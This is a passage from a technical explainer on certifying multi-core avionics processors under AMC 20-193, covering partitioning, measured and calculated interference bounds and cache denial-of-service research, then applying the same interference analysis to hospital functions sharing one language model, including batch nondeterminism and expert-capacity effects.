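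**Capacity.** Even if each application stays within reasonable limits, their combined demand may be too high. For example, if the interconnect can carry 4 gigabytes per second and applications A, B and C can each demand up to 1.5, it can serve any two at once, but all three together could need 4.5. The applicant has to allocate the processor's resources and verify that worst-case demand does not exceed them when all the software is running. Sharp and colleagues add that the worst cases should include abnormal operation as well as normal use.

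For software verification, the applicant must show that every software component works correctly and has enough time to finish when everything on the chip is running. The permitted methods for showing this depend on the quality of the partitioning.

The applicant must exercise both data coupling and control coupling during testing, including any use of shared memory. Data coupling means that one component depends on data it does not fully control, and control coupling means that one component influences how another executes.

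Components that share data can produce new errors when they run on separate cores. Suppose component A writes an airspeed and then an altitude to memory that component B reads. On one core, if A always finishes both writes before its window ends, B reads a matching pair. On two cores, B may read between the two writes and combine the new airspeed with the old altitude. A lock on the memory prevents this, but a badly designed set of locks can leave two components waiting for each other indefinitely. EASA and the FAA accept tests of the whole system where tests of the software alone cannot fully cover such interactions.

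At levels A and B, the applicant must detect failures inside the processor and contain their effects within the equipment, using a safety net independent of the processor if necessary. The final summary document explains how the project met each objective.

### What counts as robust partitioning

EASA and the FAA use "robust partitioning" for a platform that has both robust resource partitioning and robust time partitioning. Robust resource partitioning has three conditions:

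- Software in one partition cannot contaminate the areas where another partition keeps its code, data or input and output.
- Software in a partition cannot consume more than its allocation of shared resources.
- If hardware that only one partition uses fails, the failure cannot harm the others.

Robust time partitioning means that no partition uses more than its allocated execution time on its core or cores, whether the other cores are idle or all busy. EASA's definition explicitly includes the cases in between. Write T(f, S) for the time that partition f needs when the set of partitions S is running on the other cores, and L(f) for the time allocated to f. The condition is then

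T(f, S) ≤ L(f) for every possible S.

T has to be the time f needs to finish its work. If it were only the time f receives, a timer that cut off every partition at the end of its window would satisfy the condition, even if no partition ever completed a job. The agencies rule out this reading by requiring the applicant to meet the time limit by mitigating the interference. They separately require that all the software have enough time to finish.

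This condition is weaker than Rushby's second gold standard, which allowed no change in timing. Suppose A needs 1 ms when it runs alone, and software on the other core can add at most 0.3 ms. If the integrator gives A windows of 1.3 ms, A meets the time condition. The longer windows use an extra 1.8 ms per frame, which the first core can spare. But A's finish time still depends on B, so it fails Rushby's standard.

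According to Aventini and colleagues, engineers have settled for a bound on execution time because research projects on commercial multi-core chips mostly concluded that traditional determinism, a predictable, repeatable outcome within a specific time, was often impossible. They recommended aiming for predictable and bounded behaviour instead. The guidance still defines determinism in the traditional way, so an applicant may have to explain to an assessor why a range of execution times is acceptable.

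The bound applies to time and resource use. There is no similar allowance for one partition to corrupt another's data slightly. Applying these definitions to the hospital's AI model therefore requires deciding whether a change in the prescription checker's answers is more like a delay, which can be acceptable within limits, or contamination, which is not.

### The credit for separate verification

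Once an applicant has verified that a platform has robust partitioning, each supplier may verify its application and determine its worst-case execution time separately, without all the other software running on the other cores at the same time. A's supplier can test A while B's supplier is still writing B, much as it could on a partitioned single-core computer.

The applicant can earn some of this credit without robust partitioning. If the interference analysis shows that the design prevents or mitigates interference for a component, its supplier may verify that component separately. For example, a small program might keep all its code and data in memory that belongs to one core and never use the interconnect while it runs. Its supplier could then test it alone, even though other applications on the chip still interfere with each other. Sharp and colleagues think few programs will avoid all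 the interference channels this way.

The applicant has to test the remaining software on the real processor, with all components executing in the intended final configuration. These tests must include robustness tests of the processor's interfaces. The applicant determines worst-case execution times by analysis and confirms them under the same conditions. The agencies consider a simulation less likely than the real processor to reveal errors, because interference depends on proprietary mechanisms inside the chip that a simulation may not reproduce.

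For an aircraft with several suppliers, this can change the whole project schedule. A's supplier cannot finish its tests until B and C are ready, and a later change to C may mean testing A again. The applicant therefore has a strong commercial reason to find and mitigate interference early.

The applicant may skip the interference analysis if nothing on the chip is above Level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning. An applicant who skips it may not verify any component separately. Sharp and colleagues recommend doing the analysis anyway, because they expect it to make compliance easier.

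Separate verification also creates a risk for later modifications. In its comments on the draft, the UK CAA suggested a note saying that anyone who modifies the system must either show that robust partitioning still holds or run the tests on the target computer that the original applicant was allowed to skip. EASA and the FAA left the note out of the final versions. They ask applicants to reassess whether the guidance applies when they activate more cores or add software at levels A to C, but this reassessment does not cover how to keep credit already earned.

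### What the guidance leaves out

The EASA and FAA guidance is written for platforms on which each application is assigned to its cores at startup and stays there. It does not cover platforms on which an operating system or hypervisor can move software to another core during operation. Moving software changes which programs run at the same time and which resources they compete for, so measurements taken before a move may not apply after it.

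An applicant can still switch between fixed arrangements, such as one for normal flight and another for use after a failure, if it qualifies each one in advance. Sharp and colleagues contrast this with an office operating system such as Windows 11, which falls outside the guidance because it decides where to run each program as it goes along.

The second omission is simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs several instruction streams at once and appears to software as two or more virtual cores. These virtual cores share even more hardware than separate physical cores do. Sharp and colleagues explain that the hardware itself allocates spare capacity within the core, and that the result may be highly non-deterministic.

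EASA says it left out multithreading because the issue is not specific to multi-core processors. The FAA agrees, but adds that neither industry nor the authorities have enough knowledge and experience of multithreading to write guidance. The second reason is more informative, because a single-core processor with multithreading would still need some method of certification. CAST-32A included advice on multithreading, according to *AMC 20-193 and what it means for you* by the testing company Rapita Systems, so the newer guidance covers less of the subject.

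Applicants may use either feature, but they must explain how they will keep the system deterministic. EASA states that the omission does not exempt applicants and that the objectives of AMC 20-193 still apply. The UK CAA also wanted to require applicants to inform the regulator before using multithreading, as in EASA's earlier review item, but the agencies did not adopt this requirement.

Sharp and colleagues also compared the civil guidance with a draft US Air Force document, which is stricter in some respects. The draft requires each core that supports a safety-critical function to have its own lowest-level cache. It also forbids designers from using copies of a function on several cores of one chip as a substitute for separate hardware. They thought this second rule was perhaps the most important addition, because one hardware failure could disable all the copies. They would go further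 and use different types of hardware, so that the same fault is less likely to affect every copy.

### How applicants have used it

Transport Canada authorised CMC Electronics' PU-3000 in March 2021, before AMC 20-193 was issued. According to Aviation Today's *PU-3000 Achieves Multicore Processor Industry First Avionics Systems* (2021), it was the first avionics computer with multi-core processors certified to Level A, the highest level. Green Hills Software (2021), which supplied the operating system, reported that CMC's submission contained evidence of meeting all the CAST-32A requirements. CMC's vice president of engineering said the company had chosen that operating system partly for its robust partitioning. Green Hills Software's later page *CMC Electronics* lists the PU-3000 and a CMC cockpit display as the first two multi-core systems certified to both DO-178C and CAST-32A.

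These claims come largely from companies selling the products. Still, the authorisation is good evidence that an applicant could satisfy a regulator at Level A with the approach that AMC 20-193 later refined.

Collins Aerospace also used CAST-32A and EASA's review item to plan a multi-core certification. According to Wind River's *Civil Certification of Multi-core Processing Systems in Commercial Avionics*, when Collins chose a processor it considered, besides speed, the chip's certification history, how long it would remain in service, whether a Level A operating system was available for it, and how independent its device controllers were from each other.

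AMC 20-193 sets objectives but leaves applicants to work out how to meet them. Sharp and colleagues, from the British defence organisations Dstl and QinetiQ and the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, therefore started developing a job aid, a set of questions for assessors and applicants. The FAA had published similar aids for software and hardware reviews but later withdrew them. Sharp and colleagues acknowledged the risk that people would treat the questions as a checklist, but judged the help worthwhile because multi-core systems are so complex.

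Sharp and colleagues assigned the objectives of AMC 20-193 to the four reviews that a certification project normally has, which cover planning, development, verification and final approval. Much of the work comes earlier than a first reading of AMC 20-193 might suggest. For example, applicants need to consider coupling in the first three reviews and error handling in all four. Sharp and colleagues recommended keeping one document on interference up to date throughout the project. They also warned that applicants may need confidentiality agreements with chipmakers to get the necessary details, and that the regulator may need access to the same material.

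Their conclusions came from workshops among specialists with mainly military experience. They did not test whether their questions led to better or faster certification.

Sharp and colleagues also thought robust time partitioning was much less likely than spatial partitioning to be achievable with current hardware features alone. Some combinations of hypervisor and operating system may provide it, but this could sacrifice much of the processor's capacity. If this assessment is right, many applicants will have to rely on measurements, safety margins and extensive tests of the complete system, and will lose some of the savings from separate verification.

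Airbus Helicopters had to change its design process. Engineers normally start with the requirements for the whole system and work down to the hardware and software. Aventini and colleagues found this insufficient because a problem inside the chip could make the planned software arrangement unworkable late in the project. They now feed results from the hardware and software teams back into the system design as early as possible. They suggest, for example, grouping partitions by assurance level and allowing only certain groups to run at the same time, so that less critical software cannot disturb a critical function.

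The results apply only to one combination of chip, software and use. If Airbus Helicopters has to replace the chip, it must repeat the entire system process, which adds cost and delay. Aventini and colleagues suggested that custom processors designed for predictable timing could eventually make much of this work unnecessary, but they did not consider them mature enough for widespread use. For now, applicants therefore have to measure how commercial chips behave.

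## Measuring and bounding interference between cores

To find out how much software on one core can delay software on another, engineers model the chip, use the model to list the interference channels, and stress each channel with small test programs. They then measure the slowdown, which is a task's execution time under contention divided by its execution time alone. If the slowdown is too large, they limit the interference and measure again.

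PHYLOG is a French method that organises this work into evidence for a certification authority. The French civil aviation authority funded it from 2016 to 2020, and a follow-up project from 2021 to 2025. ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, turned the objectives of CAST-32A, the predecessor of AMC 20-193, into templates for assurance arguments. It reports that certification authorities validated the templates. Boniol and colleagues first applied the method to KEYSTONE, a Texas Instruments chip with several kinds of core, in *PHYLOG certification methodology* (2020).

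### From a model of the chip to a list of channels

PHYLOG's modelling language, PML, gives every component of a chip a role. According to *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024), an initiator such as a core issues requests, a target such as main memory answers them, and a transporter such as a bus carries them. A transaction is one use of the chip by a piece of software, described by all the components the request passes through.

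In the next step, interference calculus, engineers work out which combinations of transactions could affect each other. If core 1 reads main memory while core 2 writes to it, both transactions use the same bus and the same memory, so they may interfere. If each core reads from its own memory, the transactions should not interfere. Engineers check both kinds of prediction with micro-benchmarks, programs that each repeat a single transaction. If two supposedly independent transactions slow each other down, the model is wrong, and the engineers have to correct it and repeat the analysis.

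The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cores. If each core can perform 10 kinds of transaction, there are 10,000 combinations with four cores and 100 million with eight. Lesage and colleagues mention treating identical parts of the chip as interchangeable as one way to reduce this number.

In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) applied PHYLOG to the Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer with four cores. Each core has a private first-level cache, and all four share a larger second-level cache. They identified the obvious interference channels, which are the shared cache, the bus and main memory, but also the private caches, which an engineer listing only shared hardware would have left out.

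The private caches are exposed to interference from other cores because the shared cache must hold a copy of everything in them. Suppose function A keeps a table in core 1's private cache, and function B, on core 2, reads enough data to push the copy of that table out of the shared cache. The hardware then removes the table from core 1's private cache as well, even though B never accessed that cache, and A has to fetch the table again from main memory.

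Khelassi and colleagues modelled some parts of the board, including its graphics processor, as single blocks because the manufacturer had published little about them. They noted that the model would need revision if these parts turned out to affect the applications.

**Accelerators.** Missing documentation is a bigger problem for accelerators, the specialised processors that run neural networks and other heavy calculations. Lesage and colleagues extended PML to cover them and sorted them into four categories:

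- A tightly coupled accelerator is part of a core, so its requests count as the core's own.
- A passive accelerator only answers requests, so the model treats it as a target, like memory.
- A semi-active accelerator starts work when a core tells it to, but then reads and writes shared memory itself.
- An active accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), works independently and generates many memory requests of its own.

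The same product can fall into different categories depending on how a chipmaker connects it. NVIDIA's open-source deep learning accelerator is passive if it has its own memory, semi-active if it uses the system's memory under a core's control, and active if it comes with its own microcontroller.

If only one application uses a GPU at a time, the model can treat the whole GPU as a single initiator, regardless of which internal core does which calculation. If several applications use it at once, the way work is allocated to cores matters, and the rules for this are not public on most commercial GPUs. Lesage and colleagues considered giving each application its own group of cores on an NVIDIA GPU. But this relies on undocumented features, and the guidance on airborne hardware requires applicants to use a commercial device within its manufacturer's specification.

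The software that drives an accelerator can also change the list of interference channels. One NXP chip has a neural processor that supports only some of the functions a network may need, and the supporting software may run the rest on the ordinary cores. An integrator who assumes that a neural network runs entirely on the accelerator may therefore miss the interference it causes elsewhere.

### Measuring a slowdown and removing it

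Khelassi and colleagues also tried the later steps on the Raspberry Pi 4. They ran test programs alone and then alongside stress programs that looped endlessly on other cores. One stress program repeatedly read from a chosen part of the shared cache, and another saturated the bus and main memory. They timed each section of the test programs 100 times in both conditions.

They used this data to train a neural network to predict the slowdown of other code. At first its accuracy was 42%, partly because it gave little weight to instructions that use memory. Training it to focus on code that often accesses the shared cache raised the accuracy to 72%. These predictions can show programmers which code to improve, but they cannot establish the worst-case slowdown because they are wrong more than a quarter of the time.

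To limit interference, they proposed recording the slowdown for every pair of tasks and preventing pairs above a chosen threshold, such as 1.5, from running together. In their trial, the protected task multiplied matrices every 100 ms and had to finish within 30 ms. It met every deadline when it ran alone, but missed about half when it ran alongside a program that wrote large amounts of data every 200 ms, because the two overlapped on every second job. When a monitor froze the interfering program during heavy use, the task met all its deadlines again.

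Khelassi and colleagues call their results preliminary. The trial covered only 100 jobs, and the monitor checked every 50 ms, which is longer than the deadline it had to protect. The description is inconsistent about whether the two programs ran on the same core or on different ones. If they shared a core, some of the delay came from the programs taking turns on the processor, not from competing for memory.

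### Calculating a bound

Measurements give the slowdown in the cases someone tried. A bound needs an argument that covers every case. The simplest such argument multiplies the number of requests a task makes by the longest time each can wait:

T ≤ C + N × k × d,

where C is the task's time alone, N is the number of memory accesses it makes, k is the number of other cores, and d is the longest delay that one other core can add to one access.

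Suppose a task takes 2 ms alone and makes 20,000 memory accesses, and three other cores can each delay every access by at most 50 nanoseconds (ns). Contention then adds at most

20,000 × 3 × 50 ns = 3,000,000 ns = 3 ms,

and the task takes at most 5 ms. It just fits a 5 ms window, with nothing to spare.

The figure of 50 ns is realistic for one competing request. Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, and each bank stores its data in rows, only one of which can be open at a time. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bank typically needs 45 to 65 ns between requests for different rows, and that this time has hardly changed across generations of memory. At 60 ns, the paper's figure for the memory in both the Raspberry Pi 4 and 5, contention adds 3.6 ms and the task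 no longer fits.

The formula also assumes that each access waits for at most one request from each of the other cores. Many processors let a core send several requests before the first completes. If each of the other cores could have four requests ahead of every access, contention could add 12 ms instead of 3 ms. *LMS-AR*, a 2026 proposal for limiting memory traffic, warns that one core's request can delay another's by orders of magnitude, depending on factors such as the banks and rows they use. The analyst therefore needs to support d with evidence about the memory controller, including the order in which it serves requests.

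Even with the right value of d, the formula covers only delays on the way to main memory. It assumes that other cores cannot delay the task when the task's data is in the cache.

### A channel missing from the list

Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. They tested five processor configurations on four small computers (the Raspberry Pi 2, Raspberry Pi 3, Odroid C2 and Odroid XU4). On each, a victim program ran on its own core and repeatedly read data that fitted in the shared cache but not in the core's private cache. They timed it alone and then with one, two or three attackers on the other cores. Each attacker simply stepped through an array too large for the shared cache, either reading or writing.

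Four of the five configurations had in-order cores, which execute instructions in sequence. Reading attackers had little effect on these cores, but three writing attackers made the victim on the Raspberry Pi 3 up to 346 times slower. At that rate, a task that takes 2 ms alone would take almost 0.7 seconds. Researchers had believed that in-order cores suffered less from memory contention because they are simpler.

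The usual defence is to divide the shared cache so that no core can push out another's data. Bechtel and Yun gave each core an equal part of the Raspberry Pi 3's cache. With three writing attackers running, the victim's miss rate (the share of its requests for which the data was not in the cache) fell from 20.25% to 0.32%, but the victim still ran about as slowly as before.

The likely explanation is a small structure inside the cache called the write-back buffer. When a program changes data, the new value may at first exist only in the cache, which must save it to main memory before reusing the space. Since memory is slow, the cache puts outgoing values in the write-back buffer and continues with other requests. But the buffer has only a few entries, and when they are all full, the whole cache stops accepting requests until one is free, which can take hundreds of processor cycles.

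A blocked cache cannot return even the data it already holds. Giving the victim its own part of the cache does not help, because all the cores still share the buffer. The attackers' writes constantly fill the buffer, since almost every write brings new data into the cache and pushes changed data out.

Bechtel and Yun supported this explanation with a simulated four-core processor. Earlier researchers had attributed slowdowns of up to 21 times to a different buffer, which tracks unfinished memory requests. Bechtel and Yun therefore made that buffer large enough never to fill, but the cache still became blocked. Enlarging the write-back buffer reduced the blocking and sped up the victim. Turning on the prefetchers, which fetch data before a program requests it, slowed the victim by a factor of more than four. The simulation shows that the write-back buffer can cause this kind of slowdown, but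 it is not a direct observation of that buffer in the Raspberry Pi 3.

On the Raspberry Pi 3, ordinary programs also slowed down, by up to 81 times for programs that process images and up to 5.4 times for a set of smaller programs that rarely needed the shared cache. These were cheap consumer boards under deliberate attack, so the figures are a poor guide to how much any particular aircraft computer would slow down. But robust partitioning has to hold whatever the software in another partition does, and a faulty maintenance function could easily get stuck writing through a large array.

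The write-back buffer also invalidates the 5 ms bound. Suppose the task's 20,000 memory accesses are the misses among 100,000 requests to the shared cache. The formula adds no delay for the other 80,000 requests, which are hits. If a blocked cache delays these hits by an average of 50 ns each, they add 4 ms, and the task takes up to 9 ms.

Dividing the cache would lower the calculated time without fixing this problem. If it cut the misses to 320, the formula would give a time of about 2.05 ms. The arithmetic would be correct, but the formula omits an interference channel that could still delay each of the remaining 99,680 requests by 50 ns, so the task could take about 7 ms.

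**Cache banks.** Many shared caches consist of banks that can serve requests in parallel, and certain bits of a memory address determine which bank holds the data. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Manley and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which attackers sent all their requests to one bank and slowed a victim by up to 10 times, even though the victim had its own core and its own part of the cache. In the paper's own tests on a Raspberry Pi 4, the slowdown reached 8.7 times when victim and attackers used the same bank and disappeared when they used different banks, so the interference came from the bank and not from the bus leading to it.

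### Limiting each core's traffic

Cores cause most of this interference by sending too many requests, so one remedy is to limit how many each core can send. MemGuard, the best-known software for this, gives each core a budget of memory transactions for a fixed period (Chen, Yun and Mancuso, 2026, *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*). A hardware counter counts these transactions and interrupts the core when the budget runs out. MemGuard then keeps the core busy with a task that needs no memory until the next period begins. With a limit of 100 megabytes per second, a period of 1 ms and 64 bytes per transaction, the budget is about 1,560 transactions.

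The original version counted only cache misses, so it did not distinguish writes from the less harmful reads. Bechtel and Yun added a separate budget for data written back to memory. On the Raspberry Pi 3, limiting each attacker to 100 megabytes of writes per second reduced the victim's slowdown from 345 times to 1.34 times, and a limit of 50 megabytes per second reduced it to 1.2 times. The attackers could still read up to 500 or 1,000 megabytes per second. Most ordinary programs ran about as fast with these limits as without them, although programs that write a lot would slow down more.

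A traffic limit can also lower the calculated bound. Suppose each of the other three cores may make at most 2,000 memory accesses in each 1 ms period, and the first period starts when the task's 5 ms window does. Together they can then make at most 30,000 accesses in the window. If each access delays the task once, by at most 50 ns, contention adds at most 1.5 ms, and the task finishes within 3.5 ms instead of 5 ms. Lesage and colleagues call an analysis job-driven if it counts an application's total requests in this way, and request-driven if it examines the delay of each request separately. An analyst can calculate both bounds and use the lower one.

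This protection slows the software on the limited cores. The earlier cache-bank experiments used software similar to MemGuard to limit requests to the shared cache. Keeping the victim's slowdown below 1.1 times required making other tasks up to 300 times slower. One reason was that a core could use its whole budget in a short burst at the start of each millisecond, so only a very small budget kept the burst harmless. On an aircraft, the functions on the limited cores have deadlines too, and their suppliers would have to determine their execution times again with the limits in force.

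Shorter periods allow smaller bursts but require more interrupts. The developers of MemPol, a competing regulator, had reported that MemGuard made a program 1.79 times slower with a period of 32 microseconds, even when the program stayed within its budget. Chen and colleagues, working with some of these developers, reproduced the figure and found that the test program had been sharing a core with the part of an old MemGuard version that managed the timer for all the cores. A newer version made the program only 1.09 times slower. MemPol avoids these interrupts by watching the counters from a separate processor, but a core can exceed its limit between two checks. *ETM²* (Zuepke, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the tracing circuits built into many Arm chips, which react quickly with little help from software.

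Sullivan, Manley and colleagues built a regulator into the hardware of a simulated processor and gave each core a separate budget for every cache bank. When attackers targeted a single bank, the regulator reduced the victim's slowdown from 3.52 times to 1.03 times. A single budget for the whole cache protected the victim equally well, but it made a harmless test program 5.49 times slower on a cache with four banks. With a budget for each bank, that program was 1.5 times slower, because it spread its requests across all four.

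Main memory has the same problem on a larger scale. If every request goes to a different row of the same bank, each 64-byte transfer takes a full row cycle, and a 60 ns cycle allows only about 1.07 GB/s. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues measured 1.04 GB/s on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin AGX, which has a peak rate of 204.8 GB/s. An integrator who can only limit total traffic, and wants a guarantee for every access pattern, can plan on only about 0.5% of the peak rate. Setting a separate limit for each memory bank gave less critical programs 5.74 times more throughput on average, with the same protection for the critical task. That last result also came from a simulated processor, and an avionics company that buys finished chips cannot build per-bank limits into them.

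### Measured and calculated worst cases

A common objection to all these experiments is that they find only the largest delay seen so far, which may be much smaller than the largest possible delay. On the Odroid XU4, for example, the original write-based attackers made a victim about 20 times slower. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020) later reported a slowdown of about 111 times on the same board, from attackers that kept the cache blocked for longer by sending all their requests to a single bank of main memory.

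A test may show little interference only because of the stress program it used. In the same 2020 tests, none of six attackers had much effect on a Raspberry Pi 4 victim whose data fitted in the shared cache. Later attackers, aimed at individual cache banks, slowed a different victim on the same type of computer by a factor of more than eight. An applicant with only the 2020 results might have concluded that the cache was safe to share.

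Analysis can cover combinations that nobody has tested, but only if it uses a correct description of the processor. Lesage and colleagues note that methods for calculating worst-case execution times depend on accurate processor models, which can be complex to validate. PHYLOG uses a less detailed model that describes only the paths requests can take. Engineers can use it to identify where interference may occur, but they still have to measure how large the interference is.

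Safety margins help when the measurement is close to the true worst case. If a supplier measures 4 ms under contention and reserves 5 ms, the extra 25% may cover a slightly worse alignment of requests. But a supplier who had measured the 20-fold slowdown on the Odroid XU4 would have needed a margin of about 455% to cover the slowdown from the attack programs that Bechtel and Yun wrote a year later. Nobody would choose a margin that large unless they already suspected the interference channel.

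Some engineers nevertheless see measurement as the best evidence available. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) argues that verification techniques of this kind seem the most promising way to assure authorities that an applicant has mitigated interference sufficiently, but acknowledges that such certification is at an early stage. Rapita Systems, which sells timing tests, considers measurements under interference necessary even on a platform designed for robust partitioning. Measurement and modeling also complement each other, since analysts need measurements to check the model and testers need it to decide what to stress.

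Traffic limits strengthen both kinds of evidence because they rule out the most extreme behaviour instead of predicting it. They can even reduce interference through an unlisted channel, if that channel depends on the traffic they limit. But a limit on main-memory traffic would not stop attackers whose data stays in the shared cache from overloading one of its banks. To prevent that, the integrator must limit requests to the cache itself, and will do so only if cache banks are on the list of channels, so the bound still depends on how complete that list is.

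## Identifying what functions share when they run on one AI model

Suppose a hospital group runs two functions on one language model. The dose checker reads each prescription along with the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and warns a pharmacist if the dose looks wrong. The marketing writer drafts newsletters. The dose checker's failures are much more serious than the marketing writer's, because a missed overdose can kill a patient. An engineer can judge whether the two can share a model by looking for interference channels, as an avionics integrator would.

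### Three tests

Rushby's second gold standard, under which other partitions must not affect a function's behaviour or performance, suggests three tests:

- Does running the marketing writer change the dose checker's answers or timing?
- Does changing the marketing writer change the dose checker?
- Can the instance of the model assigned to dose checking also write newsletters?

Each function on an aircraft computer has its own code, so changing one function raises much the same problem for the others as running it does. On a shared AI model, changing a function can raise a different problem, depending on how it is changed. New instructions for the marketing writer affect only its own requests, but fine-tuning the model to write better newsletters also changes the weights that the dose checker uses.

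The flight controls' partition contains only the flight control program, so no fault can make it start planning routes. Rushby therefore did not need to consider whether one function could do another's job. Functions that share a language model are not limited in this way, because every request has access to all the weights. It is as if every partition held every other partition's code, and the input determined which code ran.

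If a patient's notes end with a few lines copied from an advertisement, the dose checker might continue the advertisement instead of checking the dose. This could happen even if nobody had used the model for marketing, so it is not interference in the avionics sense. But a safety analysis of the dose checker must still consider more than errors in dose checking.

### Hardware and memory

An engine is the program that receives requests, groups them into batches and runs the model. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. The engine stores one copy of the weights, which requests only read. Each request also needs its own memory, mainly for the key-value cache. This cache holds intermediate results for every token so far, so the model does not recompute them for each new token. The engine divides this memory into pages and keeps a table of the pages each request uses.

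This resembles the memory tables on a partitioned aircraft computer, except that the engine's code normally separates the requests, without a memory management unit. A bug in the engine could therefore give the dose checker a page that belongs to the marketing writer. Rushby considered a similar arrangement for aircraft, called software fault isolation, in which tools check a program's memory references in advance and add run-time checks wherever the analysis can't determine whether a reference is safe. One version slowed programs by only 4%, but it gives little protection if a hardware fault changes an address after the analysis.

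In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built an engine and gave a machine-checked proof that, among other things, it writes new results only to pages private to one request and never alters a shared page after computing it. A separate analysis covers the numerical routines that run on the graphics processor (GPU). Both the proof and the analysis rely on assumptions that the proof does not check, including that the compiler is correct.

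### The batch

In exact arithmetic, most models process each request in a batch independently of the others. But computers round, and a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding in pairs gives 1000 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1010.

Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that splits a lone request's sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and so adds in pairs. When four requests arrive together, each unit takes whole requests and adds from left to right. The dose checker's result may therefore change slightly when newsletter requests arrive at the same moment.

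*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed how far such differences can spread. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, with settings that always choose the most probable token, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

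The load on the server varies, and it determines the size of the batch. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processing units that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation because repeating the same multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

Each token the model picks becomes part of its input for the next one, so the texts can drift further apart after they first differ. This makes the effect harder to handle than a delay on a multi-core chip. An integrator can absorb the delay by adding 0.3 ms to a window, but has no comparable margin for a tiny rounding difference that changes the answer.

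*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems (2.5%). *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar test on 188 requests that asked a model to call an outside program, and two of the calls changed. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, and the changes may cancel out in an overall accuracy score. But if the hospital tests the dose checker on an idle server, some of its verdicts may differ on a busy one, so the tests do not fully describe the system in use.

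**Fixing the order of the additions.** Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Xin and colleagues pointed out that results can still depend on the batch if the engine uses the batch to choose between batch-invariant routines, because two such routines can round differently from each other. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that let the batch influence this choice and fixes them before the server starts.

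Zhao and colleagues instead kept the ordinary fast routines and fixed the batch size. Most of these routines give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates text in a batch that always has 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy tokens.

BlockLock also fixes the shape of the calculation, but only for the requests that need protection. This suits a server with one critical function, because the hospital's newsletters don't need to be exactly repeatable.

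These remedies differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Time compared with ordinary serving | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Early batch-invariant routines | 1.6 times | Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 requests on one GPU |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 4.6 times | Zhao and colleagues: one generation step for 32 requests |
| CoRun | 1.7 times | Zhao and colleagues: the same step |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times | Xin and colleagues: time per output token on four GPUs |
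| BlockLock, in its faster mode | 1.005 to 1.008 times | Qi and colleagues: total time against standard PyTorch batching |

The measurements used different models, hardware and workloads, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The figure for vLLM's mode comes from the developers of CoRun, a competing method, and each of the others comes from the method's own developers. CoRun's performance depends on a busy server. With a single active request, it became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once it padded the batch to more than 64 places. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the developer of this large open model built batch-invariant routines for both training and use with minimal overhead.

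By 2026, vLLM and SGLang both offered modes meant to make outputs repeatable, but these were off by default. Qin and colleagues tested the modes by comparing the exact scores a model gave to every possible next token. With vLLM's mode, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B matched in every comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, one version of the same mode produced matching scores in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of the 90 comparisons where the engine had split the prompt differently. A mismatch does not always change the answer, but these results show that the hospital would need to test the mode with its own model and settings.

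The routines also have to be repeatable when the batch stays the same. Qi and colleagues found that a model on an NVIDIA H100 gave different answers to the same prompt even when that prompt was alone in the batch. At the 280th step, one token's score had dropped from 24.625 to 24.5, and another token overtook it. The cause was the default routine for attention, the operation in which each token draws on earlier ones. After they turned that routine off, every run matched.

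**Competition for experts.** In some models, requests can affect each other even when the arithmetic is exact. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of each layer consist of several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or more of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch, so requests in the same batch can compete for an expert.

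Suppose there are two experts with room for two tokens each. The marketing writer's two tokens come first and fill expert 1. The dose checker's two tokens would also have gone to expert 1, but they go to expert 2 because expert 1 is full. The newsletter's text therefore changes which weights process the dose checker's request, and consistent rounding cannot prevent this.

Hayes and colleagues analysed this channel in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024). Requests late in the batch are more exposed because more tokens come before them. Even the first request may be affected if each token uses several experts, since other requests can take the places its tokens need in their second-choice experts. The channel stays open if the limit on tokens per expert is smaller than the total number of tokens in the batch. An engine can close it by giving every expert room for the whole batch,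 but the extra space usually stays empty.

The guarantees behind Detent and CoRun depend on this channel being absent, because both require that a request's output depend only on its own input, apart from rounding. They worked in tests on mixture-of-experts models, but an engineer assessing another model has to check its router separately.

### The prefix cache

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a standard set of instructions. An engine can keep the key-value results for this text and reuse them when another request starts the same way. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), engines look up these results by the text alone, so one customer's request can reuse results computed for another's.

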